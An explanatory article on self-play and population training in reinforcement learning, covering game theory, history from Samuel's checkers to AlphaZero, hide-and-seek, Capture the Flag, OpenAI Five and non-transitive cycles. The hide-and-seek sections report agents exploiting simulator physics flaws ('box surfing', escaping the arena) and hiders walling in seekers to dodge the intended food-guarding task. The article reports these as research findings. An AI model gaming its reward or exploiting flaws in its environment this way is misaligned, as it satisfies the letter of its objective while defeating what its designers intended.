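# Self-play and population-based training: how learning agents come to compete and cooperate

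## What self-play and population training are

Self-play trains a computer program to act in a game by having it play against or alongside copies of itself. Population training instead has the program play with or against a set of different programs, which may include its own earlier versions, rivals or partners from other training runs, and imitations of people. A "game" here, as in game theory, is any situation in which one participant's result depends on what the others do, such as a chess match or two cars arriving at a junction together. Both methods are attractive because nobody has to write down what good play looks like or hire experts to demonstrate it. The other players supply the practice, and they can improve as the learner does.

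### Policies, rewards and kinds of game

An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action from what it has observed. In recent work the rule is usually a neural network, and learning means changing its numerical weights. A *reward* is a number that measures how well the agent did, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The reward often comes late. A backgammon program gets its one real score at the end of the game, so the learning method has to divide credit among all the moves that led to it. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, lists this difficulty among the reasons reinforcement learning had so far had few large practical successes.

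For a program that learns alone, in surroundings that follow fixed rules, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. Once there are *co-players* (other agents in the same game, whether opponents or partners), which policy is best also depends on the policies they use. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) define an ideal policy as one that does best on average over everything the co-players could possibly do, and point out that nobody can compute this outside toy problems. They describe self-play as a way around this problem, because it builds up a small set of policies during training and uses them to represent the whole range. How well the set represents that range depends greatly on the game.

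In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as in a penalty kick. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same reward, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and either both get past or both bump into each other. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, a buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both want a sale, but they disagree about the price.

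### The self-play loop

In its plainest form self-play runs like this:

1. Put a copy of the current policy in every seat of the game.
2. Play the game through and record what each copy observed and did.
3. Score the result by the rules of the game.
4. Update the policy, so that choices that led to good scores become more likely and choices that led to bad scores less likely.
5. Replace all the copies with the updated policy and start again.

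Hernandez and colleagues call this "naive" self-play because every co-player is always the latest version. The same loop works for both competition and cooperation; only the scoring in step 3 differs. In either case, the score depends on a co-player with exactly the learner's own strengths and blind spots, and the loop uses no outside standard of good play.

A designer can make step 5 stricter. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, generated its practice games with the best version so far, and a new version replaced that one only after winning 55% of the games between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaZero, which had no such check and always used the latest network.

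### The population loop

Population training needs a little more bookkeeping:

1. Start with a set of policies.
2. Choose one to train, and draw co-players for it from the set.
3. Play and score.
4. Update the learner, usually while the drawn co-players stay as they are.
5. Revise the set, for instance by adding a frozen copy of the learner or dropping a policy that no longer teaches it anything, and adjust the odds of drawing each member.

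Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, fit a wide range of algorithms into a scheme of this sort. In the two-player case its core can be a table of probabilities, where each entry gives how often policy *i* trains against policy *j*. Naive self-play is then the case in which all the probability sits on the newest policy. (Their survey uses "self-play" for the whole family, including training against past versions, so the border between the two terms is not sharp in the literature.)

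The designer now has to decide which policies to include in the set. Past versions of the learner take almost no resources to keep, but they all come from one training run and may behave in similar ways. Policies from separate runs, or policies fitted to human play, take more resources but add behaviour that the learner might never produce by itself.

The simplest way to draw co-players is to give each one equal odds. According to Hernandez and colleagues, OpenAI's team of agents for the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past selves. The chance of meeting a particular past self depended on an estimate of how much the team could still learn from it.

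Finally, members of the set can have different rewards. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained alongside "exploiter" policies that were trained only to beat particular policies then in training. An exploiter could lose to every other policy and still be useful, because it exposed a weakness for the main agent to correct.

### Two meanings of "population-based training"

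"Population-based training" (PBT) strictly refers to a 2017 method that does not involve co-players. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a better way to choose *hyperparameters*, the settings (such as the size of each learning step) that a designer normally picks by hand before training. Their method trains many networks in parallel with different settings and measures their performance at intervals. It replaces the weights and settings of a weaker network with those of a better one ("exploit"), then alters the copied settings slightly at random or draws new ones ("explore") and continues training. Li, Dalibard and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training*, later built a version for large computing clusters and used it on a model that generates human speech.

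A toy problem from the 2017 paper shows the benefit of changing settings partway through training. Two learners try to maximise 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²), starting from *a* = *b* = 0.9. One has settings that let it shrink only *a*, and the other's let it shrink only *b*. Left alone, each gets stuck at about 0.4. If one copies the other's values of *a* and *b* and then changes its settings, it can shrink the remaining number too and approach the maximum of 1.2. Jaderberg and colleagues also applied the method to machine translation and image generation, where the members of the population do not play a game with each other.

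Many papers on cooperation say "population-based training" (PBT) when they mean population training, in which one agent trains among varied partners. A designer can combine the two by copying and mutating the settings of agents that also play one another. But evidence that PBT finds good settings doesn't show that a mixed set of partners produces a good cooperator.

### Best response, equilibrium and two ways to test a policy

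One small table is enough to define the terms researchers use to judge the results of training. Two players each pick left or right.

| | Column player: left | Column player: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: left** | +1 | −1 |
| **Row player: right** | −1 | +1 |

This game can be read as a penalty kick, with left and right meaning sides of the goal. The goalkeeper is the row player and receives the number shown, and the kicker receives its negative. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against given co-players. If the goalkeeper always dives left, the kicker's best response is to shoot right every time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium here, because one of the two players would always score higher by switching sides. In the only equilibrium,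 both players choose left or right with equal probability, and their average score is zero.

A policy's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against it than in equilibrium play. Suppose the goalkeeper dives left 70% of the time. A kicker who always shoots right averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per kick, compared with zero in equilibrium, so the goalkeeper's exploitability is 0.4. A goalkeeper who dives left with probability *p* has exploitability |2*p* − 1|. A kicker who shoots at random still averages zero against the 70% goalkeeper, so those results don't reveal the flaw. A policy can therefore do well against a few opponents and still be highly exploitable.

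Now suppose both players receive the number in the table. The game changes from the penalty kick to the corridor, where each walker steps to their own left or right, and they pass if both choose left or both choose right. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. Choosing at random, half and half, is also an equilibrium, but its average score is zero. One self-play run may settle on left and another on right. Each resulting agent scores a perfect +1 with a copy of itself, but the two score −1 together in *cross-play*, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs. If many runs split evenly between left and right, the average score is +1 in self-play and about zero in cross-play. Each agent has learned a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if the partner follows it too.

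### From checkers to AlphaZero

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program for the IBM 704 computer that judged positions by a weighted sum of features such as the piece advantage. His first attempts to have one learner play both sides were mostly unsuccessful, so he split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after three black marks the program usually set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get it unstuck. Samuel reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to beat the person who wrote it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game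 of Checkers. II* (1967) acknowledged that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters.

Mathematicians had meanwhile arrived at a similar idea while looking for ways to calculate the solutions of games. Brown (1949) worked on this problem in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and in 1951 he published the procedure now known as fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly makes a best response to the opponent's accumulated past choices. The same year, in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Julia Robinson proved that when this procedure is used in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium.

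Tesauro's TD-Gammon used self-play to train a neural network that estimated the expected outcome of a backgammon position. During training, the network selected the moves for both sides, always taking the move with the best estimate for the side whose turn it was. It started from random weights, so its early play was aimless, and games could last hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. With only the raw board as input, a network trained on 200,000 games still reached a strong intermediate level, about equal to Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Another version came close to the world's best players, losing a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, but it also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand, so it did not learn from self-play alone.

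AlphaZero did without such features. For each position its network outputs a list of move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of the final result. A tree search uses both to look ahead and arrives at better move probabilities **π**, from which the program picks moves for both sides. The game ends with a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1, and training then changes the weights θ to reduce

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖².

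The term (*z* − *v*)² pulls the estimate towards the actual result, −**π**ᵀ log **p** pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and *c*‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. The search matters because at every position it gives the network a stronger player than itself to imitate.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the training games. The finished program lost none of its 100 match games to Stockfish, and lost eight of 100 to the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same general procedure to train a separate network for each game.

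### Why success at Go and chess left the question open

Chess, shogi and Go belong to a special class of games in which two players with exactly opposed interests take turns and both see the whole board. The most important of these features is that the games are two-player and zero-sum. The minimax theorem, which Robinson's proof builds on, guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, and that an equilibrium policy secures at least that value on average against any opponent. A learner that reached equilibrium by playing only itself would therefore have the same guarantee against opponents it had never met. But the theorem does not guarantee that self-play reaches equilibrium, and Silver and colleagues measured AlphaZero's results against particular programs, not its exploitability.

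Even some zero-sum games are awkward for self-play. In poker, players cannot see each other's cards and must bluff in the right proportion to play well. Rock-paper-scissors is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, so a policy that beats its predecessor may be no better overall.

The minimax guarantee does not hold outside zero-sum games. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Lloyd Shapley found a game with three choices per player in which fictitious play never settles. Berger also describes two players in a coordination game like the corridor who start on mismatched sides and update simultaneously. Each switches to suit the other's last move, so they mismatch again. He proves that in a broad class of games without ties in the payoffs, including this one, play settles if the players update in turn. But the side they settle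 on depends on where they started, so a partner from another run may have settled on the other side.

When agents have mixed motives, reaching an equilibrium may itself be the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the numbers Zhang and colleagues use, two suspects serve 2 years each if both deny the crime and 7 years each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing is the best response whatever the other suspect does, so two learners that each improve their own result will both settle on confessing and serve 7 years instead of 2. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing alone.

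## How an improving opponent teaches new skills

Self-play can be useful even in games where it may never reach an equilibrium, because it gives a learner practice at about the right difficulty. A chess beginner and a grandmaster learn little from playing each other, but a copy of the learner is always a fair match and improves whenever the learner does. Researchers call the resulting series of increasingly hard exercises an *automatic curriculum*, or *autocurriculum*, because nobody has to plan it.

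### Why an equal opponent gives the clearest signal

The Elo rating system, familiar from chess, shows why a fair match matters. Every player has a rating *f*, and the chance that player *v* beats player *w* depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(*v* beats *w*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*))/400)).

This gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the rating difference, steepest in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table shows what a learner gains from a small improvement, depending on how far ahead of its opponent it already is.

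| Learner's lead in rating points | Chance of winning | Increase in that chance from 10 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 200 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.5 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.05 |

A small improvement changes a learner's results about 26 times as much against an equal opponent as against one 800 Elo points weaker. The Elo curve is symmetric, so the same is true when the opponent is 800 points stronger.

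Reinforcement learning relies on these differences in results to change the network's weights along the *gradient*, the direction that raises the expected score fastest. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that under Elo's model the gradient is the slope of the curve multiplied by the gradient of the learner's own rating. Once the learner is far ahead, the slope is close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. The learner wins whether it plays well or carelessly, and the scores no longer separate good choices from bad ones. Training against a fixed opponent therefore stalls once the learner has clearly overtaken it. Self-play avoids this by keeping the learner near the top row of the table.

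In population training, the designer has to arrange fair matches. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues estimated their agents' Elo ratings during training and favoured co-players of similar skill, so that the result of each game stayed uncertain.

In Elo's model, a different opponent can make the learner's update larger or smaller but cannot change its direction, because the gradient of the learner's own rating does not depend on the opponent. In real games, however, a new strategy on one side can often change what the other side needs to learn. In games with strategic cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, a single rating cannot describe the players.

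### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of opponents changing each other's problem. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. An agent could move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. It could see only what was in front of it and in its line of sight.

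Hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, there were no further rewards, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Games played so far | Side | New behaviour |
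|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away. |
| About 25 million | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter. |
| About 100 million | Seekers | They move a ramp to the shelter and jump in. |
| About 110 million | Hiders | They take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building. |
| About 380 million | Seekers | They bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. |
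| Later | Hiders | They lock every box in place before building a shelter. |

Each row makes sense only after the one before it. Seekers have no use for a ramp until hiders build walls, and hiders have no reason to lock ramps away until seekers use them. At 100 million games, the seekers therefore faced a different problem than at the start, although the rules and rewards had not changed.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but the seekers responded with what the researchers named "box surfing", which exploited a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Agents also found other flaws. Some hiders ran out of the arena using boxes as shields, and some agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

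#### What the experiment needed besides self-play

The sequence also depended on scale. In a timed run, the standard set-up took 34 hours and 132.3 million games to reach ramp defence. It learned from 64,000 short pieces of play at each update, and with 16,000 or fewer, training never converged. During training, Baker and colleagues used a second network to predict future rewards. This network received information about the entire arena, including what was hidden from the agents. When they limited it to what the agents could see, training with the same computing budget never progressed beyond ramp use.

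Variety in the arena also affected how many stages emerged. With random walls, even games between one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, games with varying team sizes went through four stages, and one-on-one games went through only two, with hiders running away and sometimes carrying boxes as shields.

The researchers compared this with rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely seen before, a common way to make a learner explore without giving it a task. When the researchers defined a situation only by where the boxes were on the floor, the agents moved the boxes a great deal. When the definition included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. The designer thus had to know beforehand which details were interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opposing team gave the agents a reason to move the boxes.

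#### Did the skills transfer?

Rewards are a poor measure of progress in a contest like this one, because the average score can stay the same whether both sides improve equally or neither improves. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, with further training on each. They compared the results with those of agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek novelty.

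The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an order the agent had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites.

On a test of counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they ended up no better than agents trained from scratch and took slightly longer to reach that level, despite their practice at building shelters.

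Agents from later stages of hide-and-seek did better on tasks that required memory and navigation, but on tasks that involved moving objects into place, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. The researchers conjecture that the networks reused general perceptual features they had learned, while the building skill was too dependent on the rest of the policy to transfer. An automatic curriculum can therefore produce long sequences of new behaviour in one game without producing skills that a designer can easily use elsewhere.

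### Competition between teams, cooperation within them

Hide-and-seek also required some teamwork, because each team shared one reward. Hiders often brought separate boxes to the same building site. When defending against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider in the same preparation time, and teams of three locked 36% more. The number of locked boxes therefore grew much more slowly than the size of the team.

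When teammates share a reward, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and poor teamwork lowers it more as the opposing team improves. But sharing a reward also makes it harder to work out which agent deserves the credit. An agent that wanders off while its partner scores receives the same reward as if it had helped. The projects below handled this problem in different ways.

#### Capture the Flag

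Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams of two each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and returns to its base. The agents received the image on their screen and the points the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. Every training game used a new, randomly generated map.

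Each player takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute game, and a single win or loss at the end was too little feedback for an agent trained by plain self-play to learn anything. With the game's standard points as rewards, self-play produced competent agents, but they levelled off below strong human players.

The researchers then trained 30 agents together and gave each its own reward scheme, with a weight for each of 13 game events. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play according to its current weights. Population-based training, in the strict 2017 sense, copied and altered the weights themselves, based on whether they led to wins.

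During training, the reward for picking up the enemy flag fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them score roughly doubled. Following a teammate who had the flag became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base became more frequent towards the end. The final agents also had a new kind of network with a memory and two processing speeds, so the learned rewards were not the only reason for their success.

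Forty people who had played similar games then joined the agents in randomly mixed teams, without knowing which players were human. On maps new to everyone, a pair of humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and even these mixed teams had about a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. This is weak evidence, because a strong agent can improve its team's chances by playing well without adapting to its partner.

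The agents also aimed faster and more accurately than humans. They hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for humans, and tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than humans.

In a separate test for weaknesses, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, practised against one fixed pair of agents. On a single complex map, they were winning consistently after six hours because they had worked out the agents' usual routes and planned around them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time even after twelve hours of practice.

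#### Simulated soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) applied a similar method to two-on-two soccer in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*. Each player's body was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. Players could accelerate, turn and jump, and could kick the ball by spinning quickly. They could move through one another, so there were no fouls.

The population had 32 agents, and the researchers drew four at random for each match, so an agent regularly had different teammates and opponents. They gave the agents simple individual rewards to get them started and used population-based training to adjust how much each reward counted, along with its *discount factor*, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. An agent could therefore pursue individual rewards only in the short term while still working towards a goal much later in the match.

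At first the agents moved at random, then they all chased the ball, and eventually they showed signs of coordinating. As their behaviour changed, the reward weights shifted from immediate individual rewards towards the result of the match. The change came from selecting agents according to whether they won, as none of the individual rewards encouraged cooperation by itself.

#### OpenAI Five

OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 controlled a larger team and used a simpler rule for sharing rewards. Dota 2 has five players on each side, each controlling a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions per hero. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used five copies of one network to control the five heroes.

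A setting called *team spirit*, written τ, determined how much of each reward a hero shared. If a hero earned ρᵢ by its own actions and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8, and the others receive 0.3 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 1. The team's total is 5 in both cases.

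The aim was for heroes to act for the whole team, sharing all rewards equally (τ = 1). But if they had done this from the start, each hero's reward would have varied mostly because of what the other four were doing. Berner and colleagues therefore started τ at 0.3, so that heroes could first learn to move and fight, and raised it to 1 during training. They also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's to keep the game zero-sum.

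Besides the reward for winning, Dota 2 heroes earned points for gold, experience, health and destroyed buildings, and lost points for dying. In a smaller experiment, the researchers based the reward only on winning or losing. The system still reached basic competence, consistently beating a hand-written program, but it needed far more practice. The plain self-play agent in Capture the Flag, by contrast, learned nothing without extra rewards.

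OpenAI Five lost both of its matches at the main Dota 2 tournament in August 2018. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played the public for four days and won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Excluding those games, it won about 99%. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

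OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and it still relied on hand-written rules to choose which items to buy and which abilities to improve. AlphaStar, from the same period, learned partly from records of human games.

### From simulated players to physical robots

The agents in these projects controlled either game characters or very simple bodies. DeepMind later moved to simulated humanoids. *Team Players*, a newsletter summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes teams that Siqi Liu, Guy Lever, Zhe Wang and colleagues trained to run, pass, defend and score on a physically realistic virtual pitch.

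*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford, used self-play to help train a small physical humanoid robot for one-on-one soccer. The robot learned to walk, turn, kick and get up quickly after a fall, and to switch smoothly between these movements. It also learned to anticipate where the ball would go and to block shots. The opponent matters most for blocking, which is useful only when another player shoots.

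The agent trained in simulation because trial and error can damage expensive hardware, as *Robo-Football From Simulation to Reality*, from the same newsletter, explains. The researchers then ran the trained agent on robots 20 inches (about 50 cm) tall on a scaled-down field. Science News' *Reinforcement learning AI might bring humanoid robots to the real world* covered the work as one of two papers in the journal *Science Robotics*. Publication in a journal makes the work easier to assess than a company's demonstration video.

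Many of the more recent claims about robots come from companies and concern other ways of learning. In August 2026 Skild AI announced S1, a model that it says can learn a ten-minute task from one video. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that there is no technical report, and that the headline success rate of 66% comes from an unreleased internal test with no trial counts or outside comparison. The day before, Generalist AI had announced a model that learns from a demonstration lasting a few seconds. Both models learn from examples of the task, so even a well-documented success would not show what an improving opponent can teach a robot.

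### What "emergent" means here

Researchers often call the behaviours in this section *emergent*, meaning that nobody wrote them into the policy or rewarded them specifically, but they helped agents earn more reward in their environment. For example, hiders in hide-and-seek learned to build forts without being instructed to. They were rewarded for staying out of sight, and they had time to prepare and boxes that they could lock in place to block a seeker's view.

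A variant of hide-and-seek shows how much depends on these details. Baker and colleagues scattered food around the centre of the arena and rewarded seekers for collecting it, while hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, which was much easier than protecting the food and which the rules did not discourage.

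Behaviour can also be partly emergent. In OpenAI Five, designers who knew the game chose what to reward. They partly decided where heroes went, because a hero lost 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong lane (lanes are the main paths across the map). They did not specify when to attack as a group, although Berner and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards probably influenced the system's style of play.

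The environment also limits how far the process can go. Baker and colleagues doubt that their version of hide-and-seek would produce more than the six stages they saw, because there are only so many useful things to do with boxes and ramps. Competition also rewards any strategy that works in the simulation, even one that exploits errors in its physics. Box surfing worked against locked ramps, but it would fail in the real world because a person standing on a box can't move it by pulling on it.

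## Why beating the last version need not mean getting better

Each round of self-play trains a policy to beat the latest version, and the designer hopes that it will beat all the earlier ones too. In a transitive game it will, because if C beats B and B beats A, then C also beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes transitivity, and that in a non-transitive game a long series of policies can each beat the one before without any overall improvement.

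In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can keep beating its last version without getting better. Suppose the first version always plays rock, and each new version is the best response to the one before. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the learner is back where it started after three steps, and would be again after 3,000.

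The same thing can happen when a policy changes gradually. Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Pick Your Battles* that in rock-paper-scissors, learning to beat rock makes a policy more like paper, so it does worse against scissors. If the learner trains against several opponents at once, the changes they cause can cancel out. This doesn't happen in Elo's model, where every opponent pushes the learner in the same direction.

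### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games fall somewhere between these two cases. To describe them, let φ(*v*, *w*) be the average margin by which agent *v* beats agent *w*, with a negative number for a loss. A zero-sum game is *symmetric* if both sides choose from the same policies and φ(*v*, *w*) = −φ(*w*, *v*). Chess qualifies if each pair plays twice and swaps colours. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of two parts:

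φ(*v*, *w*) = [*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)] + *c*(*v*, *w*).

The part in brackets is transitive. It gives each agent a single skill rating *f*, and the agent with the higher rating wins. The remainder, *c*, is cyclic, which means each agent's gains and losses in *c* average out to zero over all opponents.

The two parts are easy to calculate if the results are known. The rating *f*(*v*) is *v*'s average margin against all agents, and *c* is what remains of each margin after subtracting the difference between the two agents' ratings. For a given *v*, the average of *c* is therefore *f*(*v*) − *f*(*v*) plus the average rating of all agents. The average rating is zero because each agent's winning margin is its opponent's losing margin, so *c* also averages to zero.

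In this example, A, B and C are successive versions of an agent, and a cyclic term of 0.5 favours B over A, C over B and A over C. The table shows the margins for two sets of skill ratings.

| Match | Skills 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | Skills 0, 0.3 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| C against B | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| C against A | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |

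With the smaller skill differences, A beats C by 0.3, so the three versions form a cycle. With the larger ones, C beats A by 0.1 and there is no cycle, although the cyclic term is the same. In this example, the cycle disappears once each version's skill is more than 0.25 above the last's. Self-play can therefore work well in a game with a cyclic part, as long as skill grows fast enough to outweigh it.

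The theorem does not give the size of the cyclic part of a particular game. The ratings also depend on which agents go into the average and how much each one counts, so adding opponents can change the ratings.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a game with no skill part at all to show what self-play does in the worst case. In the *disc game*, an agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates (*v*₁, *v*₂), and

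φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from *v* anticlockwise to *w*. An agent therefore beats opponents less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. For every opponent it beats, an agent at the point directly opposite that opponent, across the centre, would beat it by the same margin, so its results average to zero. Three agents evenly spaced on a circle around the centre play rock-paper-scissors, and their margins grow with the circle's radius.

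The best response to any opponent away from the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it, so four best responses in a row lead back to the same place. A learner that improves in small steps doesn't do any better. The direction that helps it most against its own copy is (*v*₂, −*v*₁), at right angles to the line from the centre. Each straight step in that direction also takes it slightly outward, so it spirals to the rim and then keeps circling.

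After a step of size η, the new version beats the previous one by η times the square of the previous version's distance from the centre. The centre is the equilibrium because it ties with every opponent, and an agent's exploitability is proportional to its distance from the centre. As the agent moves outward, each new version therefore beats the last one but is more exploitable.

The disc game is artificial, but similar cycles can occur when players must divide limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly spread coins over several areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and the player with more areas wins the game. With ten coins and three areas, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 4, 2), which beats (6, 3, 1), which beats (5, 5, 0).

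Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on this version of Blotto and on a related game in which small changes to a policy have small effects. The final agent from self-play did worse than the agents from three methods that train against mixtures of past versions. One of these was the researchers' own method, rectified Nash response. When they kept every agent that self-play had produced, the collection slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Blotto but still came last in the related game. Self-play had evidently produced useful Blotto strategies that its final agent did not use.

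### Looking for cycles in a training run

Hernandez and colleagues looked for cycles in policies trained by reinforcement learning. In their game, two players play ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, remember the last three rounds, and try to get the higher total score. They trained a policy for 12,800 games with each of several self-play schemes, saved 100 versions during each run, and had the versions from the same run play one another.

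The results form a *win-rate chart*, a square table with one row per version, from oldest to newest. In each row, entries to the left of the diagonal are that version's results against older versions, and entries to the right are its results against newer ones. If training made steady progress, every version would beat the older ones and lose to the newer ones.

| Opponents during training | Pattern in the chart |
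|---|---|
| Latest version only | Versions beat the one just before them, but further back they alternate between winning and losing |
| All past versions, with equal odds | Close to steady progress |
| The newer half of past versions, with equal odds | Versions tend to beat that half but lose to versions just outside it |
| All past versions, with extra weight on recent ones | Cycles similar to those with the latest version only |
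| Past versions, weighted by an equilibrium calculation | Some progress, but versions after the 37th lose to versions 20 to 26 |

The researchers added the extra weight on recent versions to fix a bias. If every available version is equally likely to be chosen for each game, early versions are chosen more often over the whole run because they have been available for longer. Correcting this brought back the cycles, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the correction went too far. At least in this game, a policy seems to need regular practice against its oldest opponents.

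Each entry in the charts is a win rate estimated from 30 games, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Each chart comes from one training run, although the researchers describe the behaviour as typical of many. They caution that the results may not apply to games with more players or games where the players' interests are not exactly opposed, and that rock-paper-scissors has an unusually simple structure.

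When they compared whole sets of saved versions, they were surprised that the set from plain self-play did about as well as the others or better, even though its chart showed the clearest cycles. Their explanation is that plain self-play quickly finds rock, paper and scissors, and that a mixture of these can reproduce almost any policy in the game. As in Blotto, cycling is a bigger problem for a designer who keeps only the last version.

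### Do real games look like spinning tops?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people play to find out who is more skilled share a common shape. Its height represents skill, and its width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre.

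#### How long cycles can be

The paper proves that long cycles exist in a large class of games. Suppose each player can use its opening moves to encode an identification number while either side can still win. Each strategy reads the other's number, looks up in a shared table which of them should win, and plays for that result, losing on purpose if necessary. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies.

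If each player can send *n* bits of information in this way, the cycle can have about 2ⁿ members. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for a cycle of 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

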